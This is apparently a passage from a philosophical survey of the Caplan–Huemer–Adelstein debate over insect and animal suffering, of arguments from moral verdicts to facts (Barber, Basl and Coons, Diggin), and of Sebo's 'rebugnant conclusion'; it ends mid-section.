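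Caplan points out that anyone can reverse an argument from *a* to *b* and reason from *not-b* to *not-a* instead, so we have to weigh the plausibility of *a* against that of *not-b*. Here *a* is the claim that it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to build a swimming pool, and *b* is the claim that it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to ants to build one. Since *b* is a special case of *a*, anyone who denies *b* must deny *a*. Caplan finds *a* somewhat plausible but *not-b* overwhelmingly plausible, so he gives up *a*. He thinks nobody can prove a basic moral premise, so we can only judge how plausible it and its implications are.

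This is a Moorean shift with unusually few premises. The house argument needs a premise about whether insects feel pain, whereas Caplan's example stipulates that the ants suffer. But *not-b* must then seem plausible to someone who really supposes that the ants suffer enormously, which is harder than finding it plausible while picturing ants in the usual way.

The example would also prove less than Caplan wants. If *a* is false, causing enormous suffering for a swimming pool is not always wrong, but causing it to pigs may still be. Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who joined the dispute in 2025, makes this point in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*. He argues that even if the suffering of very simple creatures hardly matters, almost everyone would think it crazy to burn live cats for fuel, so cows and pigs are probably above whatever threshold there is.

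Huemer replied to the mice example in a series of posts about his textbook, *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* (2021). He said that he would take the trouble to move the mice before building the pool, and that any vegan would say the same. Caplan, in a rejoinder also titled *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* (2021), specified that the builder cannot find the mice, and that they lose their home and slowly starve while looking for another. He doubted that many vegans would consider this a strong reason not to build.

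Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* (2021) that if vegans think Caplan's example is less bad than factory farming, it is irrelevant to factory farming, and if they think it is just as bad, they will condemn both. This seems right about convinced vegans. Caplan had said in 2016, though, that he was mainly trying to reach undecided people, and someone with a firm opinion about swimming pools but none about the principle could learn something from the example. But in *Ethics and Insecticide* Caplan admits that he has probably never failed so completely to persuade anyone, and that at least two friends told him his arguments had converted them to the opposite view.

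Caplan also objected to Huemer's method. Huemer had written that ethical theories should grow out of judgements about particular cases, but here he was using a theory to overrule such judgements. Huemer replied that this is sometimes justified. For example, a person who feels that foreign imports are harmful, and then hears an economist explain comparative advantage, should not conclude that the economics is false. He argued that we can know some principles only by generalising from cases, but can see directly that others are true, such as that 7 is larger than 5 or that suffering is bad. Caplan could accept that the badness of suffering is self-evident and still object, because the principle he attacks also covers how much suffering counts and whose, which makes it far less self-evident.

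### Farms and cars

In *Huemer Replies on the Ethical Treatment of Animals* (2016), Huemer reconstructed the argument in three steps.

1. It is not wrong to kill bugs.
2. If factory farming is wrong, so is killing bugs.
3. So factory farming is not wrong.

Caplan had spent most of his effort on the first step, but Huemer rejected the second. Huemer thought that to defend it, Caplan would have to show that factory farming causes no more suffering than killing bugs does, that farm animals are no more intelligent than bugs, and that people have no stronger reasons for killing bugs than for farming. He doubted the first claim and thought the other two obviously false. People would have to abandon civilisation to stop killing bugs, but they would lose only a pleasure if they stopped eating factory-farmed meat.

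In *Further Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals* (2016), Caplan conceded that cows are cleverer than bugs but disputed Huemer's other points. He cited an estimate that American cars alone kill more than 30 trillion bugs a year, and thought the bugs' total suffering was therefore very likely greater than that of farm animals. He also told Huemer to think more like an economist, arguing that people can spare very many insects through small changes, without giving up civilisation. He said he would much rather drive 10 percent less than give up animal products.

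This answers the point about sacrifice well, but it weakens the reductio. Although most people find it absurd to call driving monstrous, it is much easier to believe that we have some reason to drive 10 percent less if our cars are causing trillions of painful deaths.

Huemer also considered that Caplan might be choosing between the theory that a given pain is equally bad whoever feels it and the theory that it is worse in more intelligent creatures. On this reading, the case of insects rules out the first theory. Huemer replied that factory farming would be wrong on the second theory too, because so many animals suffer. He put the number of land animals slaughtered worldwide at about 50 billion a year, nearly all of them after a life of great suffering.

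| Badness of a farm animal's suffering, compared with a human's | Number of tortured people that would be as bad |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 5 billion |
| One hundredth | 500 million |
| One thousandth | 50 million |

Even the last row, he said, would describe the worst problem in the world by far.

Caplan replied that one thousandth was "excessive". If cows gave people no enjoyment, he said, he would feel no guilt about giving up a million of them to save a single being as intelligent as an ordinary person. But at a weight of one millionth, the suffering of 50 billion animals a year would still be as bad as the torture of 50,000 people. To avoid condemning the meat industry, Caplan needs an even smaller weight, or a decision rule under which the pleasure of eating meat justifies that much harm. The weight for insects would have to be smaller still. If an insect's death were only a billionth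 as bad as a person's, the 30 trillion insect deaths on American roads each year would be as bad as 30,000 human deaths.

Caplan, however, pointed out that Huemer drove a car and lived in a house, so he presumably thought the suffering of bugs was only microscopically bad. Caplan fairly asked why it then puzzled Huemer that someone would think the same of cows. Huemer replied that insects probably do not suffer at all, which nobody could say of cows. He also attacked the theory Caplan needed.

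### The intelligence graph

In *The Huemer Graph* (2016), Huemer objected that the argument from insects rests on too many controversial assumptions to settle anything. One is that insects feel pain like that of cows on factory farms. Another is that, even if they do, we may kill them indiscriminately and have no good reason to drive even 10 percent less. The third is that factory farming, if wrong, is wrong because it involves painful killing, not because the animals live in almost constant suffering. An insect that hits a windscreen has not endured life on a factory farm, and may suffer less than it would have in a natural death.

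The objection is sound within its limits. By Adams's bound, someone with a credence of 0.8 in each of the three assumptions could consistently give a credence as low as 0.4 to what follows from them. Caplan defended all three assumptions in *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals* (2016). He saw no reason why insects would lack pain, given its great evolutionary value. He also argued that Huemer had made little effort to find out whether insects feel pain, which suggested that Huemer too thought killing them permissible. Finally, he guessed that most people would see little difference between the various accounts of what is wrong with farming.

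Huemer thought it would be more useful to look directly at Caplan's theory of when pain is bad, so he graphed it, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and the badness of a given pain on the vertical axis. The line starts low and almost flat, so insect pain and cow pain both count for very little. Somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human, it rises steeply to about a million times its earlier height, then levels off.

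Caplan needs the steep rise to say that the suffering of billions of farm animals is unimportant while similar suffering in far fewer humans matters greatly. He also needs the second flat stretch, because otherwise Albert Einstein's pain would be much worse than anyone else's, and it would be acceptable for sufficiently clever aliens to torture people for their amusement. Huemer found the shape very odd. He doubted that anyone would have thought of it without first considering what it implied about their own behaviour, and he noted that the rise conveniently comes just after the animals people like to eat and just before any human.

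"Your graph accurately describes my view," Caplan answered. He added that cows and humans might differ so much in intelligence that a straight line would give similar results. But a straight line has no second bend, so it would imply that humans barely matter compared with any aliens as far above them in intelligence as they are above cows. In response to the charge that his view was convenient, Caplan pointed out that utilitarians make the same accusation against anyone in a rich country who denies a duty to give all their spare wealth to the poor. He said he had tried to correct for his own bias and still found that animals barely matter.

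Some of Huemer's later counterexamples test the idea that intelligence makes pain worse. In one, which comes from the philosopher David Barnett, two people have headaches and there is only one aspirin. Nobody thinks it should go to the person with the higher IQ. This case is consistent with the graph, since both people are on its upper flat stretch. Another of Huemer's cases is a stronger objection. A hospital has run out of anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist offers a drug that will leave the patient's pain just as intense but make them temporarily very stupid. If the drop in intelligence is large enough, the graph implies that the pain of the operation would hardly be bad at all, and that the patient should be reassured.

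Caplan had already amended his view to account for babies, who are less intelligent than many animals. He held that suffering also matters greatly in creatures that will normally develop human-level intelligence, though probably less than in those that already have it. The amendment might cover the drugged patient as well. But Huemer found the amended theory even less plausible than the original, because it makes how bad a pain is now depend on what will happen later, or on what usually happens to creatures of that kind. In *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, where a meat-eater defends much the same position, Huemer counts seven assumptions that it needs, including a sudden threshold in intelligence and a special rule for members of intelligent species.

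Huemer proposed instead that consciousness comes in degrees. He argued that a pain is less bad if we can turn our attention from it, and that a wholly unconscious pain would not be bad. If less intelligent creatures are also less conscious, their pains are less bad, though surely not a million times less bad for a cow. Caplan did not see why a cow should be less conscious of its pain. He expected simple minds to focus on survival and more intelligent ones to drift to impractical subjects. Neither man offered a measurement, and Caplan said they had reached an impasse.

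### Huemer's doubt about insect pain

On Huemer's theory, insects might not be conscious, and for years he was confident that they were not. *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 5* quotes his textbook as saying that they "almost certainly do not" feel pain. He wrote that they lack nociceptors, the nerve cells that produce sensations of pain in humans, and that they carry on with what they are doing even when badly injured. As long as he believed this, he could consistently condemn factory farms and still drive to work. Caplan has since acknowledged that the reductio never applied to Huemer.

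Caplan had tried to avoid the difficulty in two ways. In 2016 he argued that even if insects feel nothing, Huemer's principle implies that building a house would be wrong if they did, since the builder could live in a tent. This avoids the factual premise, but it relies on judgments about an imaginary world in which builders cause great suffering, and people have much weaker opinions about that world than about their own. In 2021 Caplan argued that moral philosophers could not have known until recent decades that insects feel no pain, so a "proto-Huemer" of earlier times should have been as committed to helping insects as the real one is to helping cows. That overstates what the principle requires. Someone who did not know whether insects suffered would have had a reason to find out, and to take easy precautions in the meantime.

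In 2025 Adelstein interviewed Huemer about insects, and Caplan published the transcript. Adelstein put the chance that insects are conscious at more than 50 percent. He said that they have nociceptors, respond to anaesthetics, endure limited pain for food, and avoid places where they have been hurt. He suggested that injured insects carry on as normal because they feel sharp immediate pain but no lasting ache, which would be of little use in so short a life. Huemer was not persuaded by the evidence from anaesthetics, because an insect might be a mechanism that responds to damage without feeling anything, and an anaesthetic would switch off that mechanism too.

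But Huemer sounded less sure in the conversation *Ethics and Insecticide* than in his textbook. Early on, he said that he had been thinking of insects as not sentient, but added, "I'm not completely sure of that." Later he said he hoped they were not sentient but "couldn't say that I know that they're not". He now says he is unsure, though he leans somewhat towards the view that insects feel nothing and has not adopted Adelstein's position.

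Adelstein kept trying to persuade Huemer in *Michael Huemer is Wrong About Insects* (2026). He reports that researchers have found nociceptors in flies, moths and bees. He also describes an experiment on insects genetically modified to detect capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. When their food contained capsaicin, they mostly stopped eating and writhed. They writhed more violently when there was more of it, and a painkiller stopped these reactions. Even so, Adelstein recommends only "deep agnosticism" about insect pain.

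Agnosticism protects Huemer less than denial did, because of one of his own arguments. In the *Dialogues*, the vegetarian tells the meat-eater that a 1 percent chance that animals matter as much as humans is enough to condemn the meat industry, since 1 percent of 56 billion animals is 560 million. Adelstein applied the same reasoning to insects, supposing a 1 percent chance that they are conscious and, if they are, a 1 percent chance that they are 1 percent as conscious as humans. Multiplying these gives one millionth, and a millionth of the 30 trillion insects on American roads is 30 million. Huemer agreed that something that probably does not matter may still require attention because it might matter enormously.

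Adelstein thinks driving may be praiseworthy. Most insects produce hundreds of offspring, nearly all of which die young and often painfully, so he infers that the typical insect life contains more suffering than happiness and that fewer such lives would be better. Cars and houses reduce insect populations, so he rejects the house argument's premise that the insects' deaths make things worse overall, which neither Caplan nor Huemer had questioned in 2016.

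Building houses is still acceptable on this view, but for a reason that hardly any house-builder has in mind. Caplan thought this only replaced one absurd conclusion with another. By the same logic, he said, it would be good to exterminate all bees, even if the loss of pollinators then starved humanity, unless other insects multiplied as a result. He also doubted that insects are miserable for a larger share of their lives than people are. Adelstein replied that if an insect lives for a week and then burns to death or is eaten alive, the good in that week probably doesn't make up for such a death.

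### The screaming walls

Adelstein's main reply to Caplan is a thought experiment in which scientists discover that every square inch of every wall in the world is a separate conscious being in unbearable agony. Adelstein argues that we would then have a duty to live in tents. It would be a bad argument to object that nothing is more obvious than that people may live in houses, since people formed that opinion before they knew about the walls.

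Huemer had made a similar point in the interview, saying that once we learn we have been doing something all along, we are inclined to think it cannot be so bad. He gave an example from the novelist Cixin Liu, in which aliens discover that their physics experiments have been destroying entire universes, and one of them concludes that destroying another civilisation cannot matter much.

The walls example is meant to show that a strange conclusion need not come from a strange moral principle. Adelstein suggests going through an argument slowly to find the surprising step. His own argument has three steps: pain and suffering are bad; whatever causes the overwhelming majority of expected suffering is very bad; and insect suffering makes up that majority. He says the first two seem ordinary and only the third is shocking. The third is a claim about how the world is, so the conclusion's strangeness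 comes from the facts rather than from a moral principle.

This is persuasive about the walls, but Caplan can resist the second step. If suffering counts for much less in unintelligent creatures, the source of most suffering might not be very bad. The step may sound ordinary only because people think of humans when they hear it. Adelstein replies by applying Caplan's theory to the walls. If they were not very clever, their agony would hardly matter, and it would not matter much if boiled lobsters suffered ten thousand times as much as a human would. This gives Adelstein his own reductio, because he finds these conclusions far harder to believe than anything he says about insects.

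He also thinks we should distrust any verdict that people reached without the relevant facts. A commenter on Caplan's post about ants went further, arguing that common sense assumes ants are not conscious, so once we drop that assumption we cannot appeal to the common-sense verdict about ants and swimming pools, and must judge the competing moral principles on their own merits. That seems right about most people's verdicts, but less clearly right about Caplan's, because he has believed since at least 2016 that insects feel pain and still thinks it fine to build the pool. A critic who thinks his judgement is unreliable has to give a reason other than ignorance of the facts, such as a lack of sympathy for such small creatures.

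Caplan did not expect to change Adelstein's mind. He called him a "bullet-biting utilitarian" who is "immune to all moral counterexamples" and would change his view only if shown that he had miscalculated what would produce the most happiness. Adelstein answered that his argument about insects does not assume utilitarianism, and that he finds the importance of insects more obvious than utilitarianism. He says he is a utilitarian because his deepest intuitions support it. He has also changed his mind because of counterexamples. He used to think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, but gave this up partly because its implications seemed wrong.

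That is enough to refute the charge as Caplan stated it. Huemer had made much the same charge against Caplan in 2021. Huemer said that when the arguments for eating meat turned out to be terrible, Caplan took this as a sign that the conclusion was too obvious to need an argument, and that when someone found a counterexample to Caplan's principle, Caplan amended the principle. Huemer thought a person could defend any awful practice that way.

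### The three positions in numbers

The general odds rule can separate these disagreements. The target claim is that suffering is equally bad whatever the sufferer's intelligence. The conclusion, which must also follow from Adelstein's view, is that the effects of driving and building on insects matter more than the benefits to people. Adelstein thinks those effects are good, while Caplan supposed his opponents would think them bad, but the conclusion is startling either way.

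The rule uses two figures. The first, *r*, is here mostly the credence that insects feel much pain. The second, *b*, is the credence in the conclusion if all the premises are true. None of the three men has given such figures, so the ones below are guesses that fit what they have said. Everyone starts with a credence of 0.80 in the target claim, so that the results differ only because of *r* and *b*.

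| Person | *r* | *b* | Multiplier | Credence in the target claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Huemer in 2021 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Huemer in 2025 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Adelstein | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The second row gives Huemer the same sense of absurdity as Caplan, but the reductio still has almost no effect because he was nearly certain that insects feel nothing. By 2025 he can no longer rely on that. The higher figure for *b* now mostly protects his principle. It reflects his willingness to call driving wrong, however inconvenient that would be, if it did cause vast suffering for small benefits. If he shared Adelstein's 0.60 for insect pain and Caplan's 0.01 for the conclusion, his credence in the target claim would fall to 0.62.

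Caplan and Adelstein both think insects probably feel pain, and more experiments would do little to bring them together. Raising Adelstein's *r* to 0.95 would leave him at 0.79. They disagree about *b*, and the examples of the ants and the screaming walls are meant to change it in opposite directions. Evidence that insects feel nothing would matter much more to Caplan than to Adelstein. With an *r* of 0.05, Caplan's credence in the target claim would barely fall from 0.80, but he could no longer use insects to support his direct intuition that cows hardly matter. He would have to defend eating meat with that intuition alone.

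## Inferring that fish feel no pain because eating them is permissible

Caplan stipulated that his ants suffer and used his verdict about swimming pools to argue against a moral principle. Someone could instead use such a verdict to argue against the claim that the animals feel anything. The argument for fish runs as follows.

1. It is permissible to eat fish.
2. If eating fish caused them severe and avoidable pain, it would not be permissible.
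3. So eating fish does not cause them severe and avoidable pain.

A parallel argument about insects starts from the premise that it is permissible for farmers to spray their crops. The second premise is that spraying would be wrong if it caused vast numbers of insects severe and avoidable pain, and the conclusion is that it does not cause such pain. This second premise is less plausible than its counterpart in the fish argument, because a farmer who stops spraying may lose the harvest, and many people would think spraying permissible even if it caused insects pain.

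Both arguments are valid, and many people accept their premises. Yet hardly anyone would present the first as biological evidence, because whether fish feel pain seems to have nothing to do with whether people may eat them. It is harder to say what is wrong with the argument, since a valid argument from plausible premises normally supports its conclusion. The answer also matters for the house argument, which casts doubt on several claims at once, including the factual claim that insects can suffer.

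### Science and moral refutation

Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, compares the fish case with several others. Some neuroscientists say they can predict a choice up to ten seconds before the person is aware of it, which threatens ordinary ideas of responsibility. Some physicists believe in many universes, and if they are right, perhaps nothing anyone does changes the total amount of good. In each case, a scientific claim, a moral belief and some background assumptions cannot all be true. The science may count against the moral belief, but it seems misguided to count the moral belief against the science. Barber calls this asymmetry science's immunity to moral refutation.

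The immunity concerns evidence only. Barber accepts that a study with racist implications deserves extra scrutiny, because racists have produced a lot of shoddy science. He also accepts that people may want stronger evidence before acting on a theory that would do great harm if false. But he denies that the moral belief is itself evidence, even weak evidence. If two physical theories had equal empirical support and only one fitted our moral beliefs, he thinks the fit would not break the tie.

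Several people have put a counterexample to Barber in which an infallible oracle announces that, if a certain theory is true, it is permissible to torture irritating neighbours. They think this makes the theory less likely. Barber suspects that they are imagining an oracle who would also confirm that torture is wrong. If the oracle can only work out what theories imply, he thinks we should re-examine our moral views instead. That is hard to accept when the theory is only slightly more likely than its rivals, since most people are far more confident that such torture is wrong than they would be in the theory.

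The immunity is awkward for moral realists, whom Barber defines as those who believe that moral discourse is a trustworthy source of true and objective judgements. If it is, those judgements ought to be usable in other fields, as chemists' findings are in biology. Anti-realists can explain the immunity more easily, because if moral claims merely express attitudes, are all false, or have no evidence behind them, they obviously cannot be evidence about fish. Since many people who reject the fish inference think of themselves as realists, Barber suggests on the anti-realists' behalf that everyone may be an anti-realist without knowing it.

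Barber leans towards realism, but he finds most of the realist's replies too quick. One reply is that nobody can get from "is" to "ought" without a moral premise to connect them, but the fish argument's second premise is such a premise. Another is that moral evidence is weaker than scientific evidence, but then it should still count for a little, and it seems to count for nothing. A third is that moral facts depend on physical ones. Mental facts do too, on most views, yet a person's sharp pain is good evidence about what their nerves are doing.

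### The closed pizzeria

The reply that Barber accepts starts from a non-moral example. You want a pizza and believe there is a pizzeria in the nearest town, so a trip there seems sensible. Then you vaguely remember someone saying that it had closed. It would be perverse to conclude that the pizzeria must be open because the trip is sensible. The trip seemed sensible only because you assumed the pizzeria was open, so you cannot use that judgment to support the assumption.

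Barber thinks the fish argument is circular in the same way, and he generalises by dividing moral judgements into principles, such as that pain is bad or that breaking promises is wrong, and verdicts about actual situations, such as that I may eat fish. People know principles a priori, meaning without evidence from experience, and discoveries about the world give them no further support. A verdict is supported only by following from principles together with facts. A scientific finding never conflicts with principles alone, and it conflicts with a verdict only when it contradicts a fact the verdict rests on.

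Barber, for instance, has no duty to run for president of the United States, because he was born in Britain. If records turned up showing that he was born in Oregon, he could not dismiss them by arguing that he has no such duty, since that conclusion depends on his having been born in Britain. Such an argument would not be circular if the verdict had independent support. If God appeared and said convincingly that eating fish is permissible, without saying why, people would have a reason to doubt the studies of fish pain.

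This explanation undermines a common way of testing principles. Philosophers often describe a case and ask what seems right in it, but this tests a principle only if the response has some support apart from that principle. Barber concludes that a realist who wants to explain the immunity must give up the idea that such responses are evidence for or against principles, and accept that at most they help people discover which principles they already hold. Caplan's ants and Adelstein's screaming walls would then prove nothing. Finding it incredible that building a house is a grave wrong would not be evidence against aggregation either, so nearly all reductio arguments about moral weight would fail.

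### The clever student

The central example in *Ought to Is* (Basl and Coons 2017) is an argument that Barber's account does not seem to cover. A student called Alec has been reading about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, or utility. He reasons as follows.

1. It is never wrong to do what maximises utility.
2. It is always wrong to kill an innocent child.
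3. So killing an innocent child never maximises utility.

Alec announces this as a discovery about the world. His reasoning sounds like a joke, but it is not circular like the pizza reasoning, because he relied on no facts, only on premises that each seem true to him on reflection. Basl and Coons add that Barber's two classes are hard to apply without already knowing which moral theory is correct. A follower of Kant may know a priori that lying is wrong, while someone who judges rules by their consequences has to find out what effects lying has.

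They also doubt that people are secret anti-realists. If people thought every moral claim was false or groundless, they would object to Alec's premises as soon as he stated them, but they object only when he draws his conclusion. And if they thought moral claims were neither true nor false, they should be puzzled when asked whether his conclusion must be true if his premises are. People readily answer yes, which is why they tell him to reconsider a premise.

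### The bomb under the bed

Basl and Coons explain the mistake with a dilemma. Anyone who infers a fact from moral premises either assumes that all of them hold regardless of the facts or does not.

They illustrate the second possibility with a man who oversleeps, wakes to the sound of hungry children, and judges that he should get up. He then does a little research.

1. I should get out of bed.
2. If there were a weight-sensitive bomb under my bed, I should not get out of bed.
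3. So there is no weight-sensitive bomb under my bed.

Reassured, he goes back to sleep. To find his mistake, we can ask how he could know the first premise. He believes that it is late, that the children are hungry, and that he has promised to feed them by ten. These beliefs either rule out a bomb or leave the matter open. If they rule out a bomb, he has assumed his conclusion, and the moral reasoning contributes nothing. If they leave the matter open, his judgment that a person in those circumstances should get up implies that they should get up even if there is a bomb, which contradicts his second premise. He can properly say only that he should get up provided there is no bomb.

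The same holds if he consulted no principle and simply felt, when he heard the children, that he should get up. His feeling was still a response to the situation he thought he was in. Basl and Coons call this idea the mediated access assumption. If a moral claim depends on some fact, reasons to believe the claim are not reasons to believe the fact unless they support the fact independently. A person at the edge of a pond may see at once that she must save a drowning child, but she has not learned from this that there is no quicksand in the way.

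Basl and Coons defend this assumption without trying to prove it. They argue partly that the bomb inference would be faultless without it, which will not persuade anyone who thinks the inference is fine. But a realist has to concede much less to accept this assumption than to accept Barber's division. People can know some verdicts directly under it, and verdicts can count for or against principles. In Caplan's example, the ants' suffering is part of the description, so his verdict does not depend on a fact that anyone still has to establish.

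The fish argument fails in the same way as the bomb argument if its first premise, that eating fish is permissible, depends on whether fish feel severe pain. Most people who think eating fish is permissible have either assumed that fish feel no such pain or never considered the question. Those who never considered it are entitled to claim only that eating fish is permissible if it causes no such pain.

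It cannot be true both that eating fish is permissible whatever the facts and that causing severe and avoidable pain is wrong whatever the facts. Together these claims imply that eating fish could not possibly cause severe and avoidable pain. But fish might have evolved brains as sensitive as ours in a world with plenty of other food, in which case eating them could have caused such pain. We can therefore know that at least one of the claims is false without knowing anything about real fish.

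Alec makes this second kind of mistake. His premises imply that killing a child could never maximise utility, but we can easily describe a situation in which killing one child would save many others. His credence that both premises are true cannot be higher than his credence in that sweeping claim.

Alec might answer that his reflections have raised his credence in the sweeping claim, say from 0.02 to 0.03. Basl and Coons do not think they need to rule this out, since he still has no reason to believe the claim. They therefore allow moral reasoning to give slight support to a factual claim, whereas Barber allows it to give none.

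### Settling the facts first

The commenter who told Caplan that common sense takes ants to be unconscious relied on a similar idea, the epistemic priority of grounding facts. On this view, people have to settle the facts that make a moral verdict true before they can be confident of the verdict. A utilitarian, for example, cannot decide first that a tax is wrong and then conclude that it must reduce happiness. If the tax turned out to increase happiness, she would keep her theory and call the tax right.

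We can sometimes learn a fact before we learn what grounds it. Basl and Coons note that we often work out what a thing is made of from how it behaves, although its behaviour depends on what it is made of. A doctor similarly infers an infection from a fever. But the doctor can take a temperature without knowing about the infection, whereas nobody can tell whether eating fish is permissible without relying on facts about fish.

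The odds rule gives the wrong answer if we forget this. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that eating fish causes the fish severe and avoidable pain, and a credence of 0.05 that eating fish is wrong. They have never connected the two claims, but then become convinced that the first implies the second. Applied mechanically, the rule cuts their credence in fish pain from 0.3 to 0.02, although they have learned nothing about fish. This is the same mistake as in the example of the rain and the football match. They should leave their credence in fish pain at 0.3 and raise their credence that eating fish is wrong to at least 0.3.

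A similar correction applies to the house argument. The confident person described earlier became less sure of sentience, weight and aggregation. But if the verdict about building depends on whether insects are sentient, it cannot be evidence about whether they are. A person who supposes that insects do suffer, and is still certain that building is not a grave wrong, must conclude that at least one of the premises about weight and aggregation is false. The last column below shows the result if those two premises are purely moral.

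| Premise | Before | After, with all three open to doubt | After, with sentience held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Weight | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Aggregation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The reductio now counts more strongly against the moral premises and not at all against the factual one. It is also harder to run, because the person may no longer be certain that building is permissible once they seriously suppose that the insects suffer. They should then give up that verdict and can keep the premises. Huemer followed this order when he earlier denied that insects feel pain, since he based the denial on their nerve cells and on how injured insects behave. His later hope that insects are not sentient is not evidence either way.

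### The unfairly cut cake

In *Ethical Evidence*, Diggin replies to both papers that moral claims can be good evidence about facts. Diggin was once looking after two children, Emily and her brother Spencer, who were supposed to share a piece of cake. Emily complained that Spencer had not cut it fairly, and Diggin inferred that the pieces were uneven. Emily could not have learned this by the same inference, because she judged the cut unfair only after seeing the pieces. Diggin had not seen them and relied on her word. So an ordinary child's testimony can provide the independent support that Barber invoked God to provide.

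Diggin thinks the bomb argument goes wrong for a reason that also applies outside morality. For example, a visitor to a zoo sees what looks like a zebra and concludes that it is not a mule disguised as one. The conclusion follows, but the visitor has gained no new reason to believe it, since a well-disguised mule would look the same.

Basl and Coons had already allowed for testimony, as long as somebody had independent access to the facts. Diggin answers that the listener can still use the testimony. Both points seem right, and they apply to moral opinion about fish. If a friend who had spent years studying the nervous systems of fish said only that it was fine to eat them, that would be some evidence that they do not suffer much. But the general opinion that eating fish is fine comes mostly from people who have never looked into it, and they are no better informed for being numerous. The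 same is true of the opinion that spraying crops is harmless.

Diggin also argues that a community can know a moral truth even if no single member has checked all the facts behind it. One example is the knowledge that the persistent poverty of many Black communities in the United States is unjust. Diggin thinks this knowledge comes partly from people who have lived in that poverty, and that social scientists may use it as evidence against the theory that poor people's own habits keep them poor. The argument works poorly for animals, because fish and insects cannot tell us what their lives are like, and most of the people who say how they should be treated benefit from the answer they give.

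### Uses that remain for moral absurdity

Moral absurdity can still count against a moral principle. Suppose that fish suffer severely when caught and that people could easily eat something else. Someone who still finds it obvious that eating fish is permissible under these conditions has a reason to doubt the fish argument's second premise. Barber's division would rule out even this reasoning, but the mediated access assumption does not, because the verdict no longer depends on a guess about what fish feel.

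A shocking implication can also justify a closer look at the science. Barber (2019), in *Is Metaphysics Immune to Moral Refutation?*, agrees that moral concerns may influence what scientists study, how much evidence people demand before accepting a theory, and when they suspect that somebody has shaped the evidence to fit a policy. A reader alarmed by a study of fish pain may reasonably ask whether the researchers mistook reflexes for suffering. If the study holds up under that scrutiny, the reader's alarm is no reason to keep doubting it. Someone who checks only the alarming studies will also miss errors in the comforting ones and end up with a biased view of the evidence.

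High stakes do not always favour the view that fish feel no pain. A fishing company might have reason to handle fish more gently even if the evidence of pain is too weak to convince a biologist.

### If consciousness is partly a moral matter

The discussion so far treats whether fish feel pain as a factual question. The writer Brian Tomasik holds that questions about which beings are conscious are partly moral. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), he suggests that we stop sorting things into conscious and unconscious, and look at what physical systems are and what they can do. In conversation notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), he and his interviewer agreed that there is probably no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, just as there is none between software that counts as face recognition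 and software that doesn't. Both also expected to care about different kinds of conscious system to different degrees.

Tomasik compares the question to asking whether a rock is a table if somebody eats off it. Once we know the rock's shape and what people do with it, there is nothing else to discover. In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis also denies that there is a fact of the matter about which entities are conscious. If that is right, then even after biologists have described a fish completely, we still have to decide whether to call its states pain, and our values may affect that decision. The fish argument might then be legitimate.

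Philosophers sometimes let moral reactions influence their theories of the mind. Barber recounts how David Papineau defended a theory on which a being's thoughts get their content from its history, including its evolution. The theory implies that Swampman, an exact copy of a human created by a stroke of lightning, has no thoughts about anything. Papineau had set aside people's intuition that Swampman does have thoughts, because he considered his theory scientific. Then a student asked whether it would be all right to eat Swampman for lunch. Papineau took the question seriously and qualified his theory.

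Barber handles such cases by distinguishing concepts that resemble sound level from concepts that resemble noise. Engineers measure sound level in decibels, and it makes no sense to dispute a reading on the grounds that nobody ought to mind the sound. Noise depends partly on what people may reasonably object to, so a distant train can be less noisy than a neighbour's radio at the same sound level. Barber suggests that the concept of a person may be like noise. Moral objections can count against a theory of such a concept, but not against the scientific findings it relies on.

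If consciousness is like noise, moral argument still cannot overturn any finding about the nerves, brains and behaviour of fish. It can bear only on whether to call the states those findings describe "pain", and the permissibility of eating fish does little to settle that. People who decline to call a fish's states pain because eating fish is permissible cannot then defend eating fish on the ground that it causes no pain. They have decided that what happens in a fish does not matter, and they still need to give a reason for that decision.

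Someone who accepts Tomasik's view, however, would be mistaken to hold the credence in insect sentience fixed at 0.90, as in the table above. On this view, the claim that insects are sentient and the claim that their suffering has weight both partly express a judgement about which processes deserve concern, so the house argument could count against either.

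## Insects outweighing humanity

In the cases so far, insects die because people want houses, roads or crops. The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023) goes further in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, arguing that utilitarians have to accept that a world full of insects could be better than a world full of people, provided there are enough insects and their lives are good.

Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism, which combines three claims. The first, hedonism, is that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The second, totalism, is that a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total. The third, maximisation, is that the right act is the one with the best results. He thinks most people should also give weight to rights in practice, but he considers one theory at a time to keep the problem manageable.

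### From people to ants

The name is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Imagine a million people who each enjoy a million units of pleasure. Many people would prefer two million people with 999,999 units each, since they are almost as happy and there is almost twice as much pleasure. Four million with 999,998 each seem better still. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from everybody, we end with an enormous population with one unit each. The total never falls, so a totalist must prefer this last population to the first. Parfit found that repugnant, as many people do.

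Suppose that a human life contains a million units of pleasure and an ant's life contains one. A town of 1,000 people then contains a billion units, and two billion ants contain two billion units. If we could create only one of these populations and the choice affected nothing else, utilitarianism would imply that we should choose the ants, a result called the rebugnant conclusion.

People may dislike the two conclusions for different reasons. Parfit's huge population consists of people whose lives are barely worth living, and pity for them may explain part of the repugnance. In Sebo's case, an ant with one unit of pleasure may be doing as well as any ant can, so people are more likely to mind the absence of humans and of everything only humans do. A hedonist values those activities only for the pleasure they bring.

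### Why Sebo accepts it

Sebo thinks it would be worse to give up any of the three utilitarian claims than to accept the conclusion about ants. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that people find implausible. People also favour themselves, their own species and the status quo, and they have poor intuitions about large numbers. We should therefore expect them to find some true conclusions about insects implausible.

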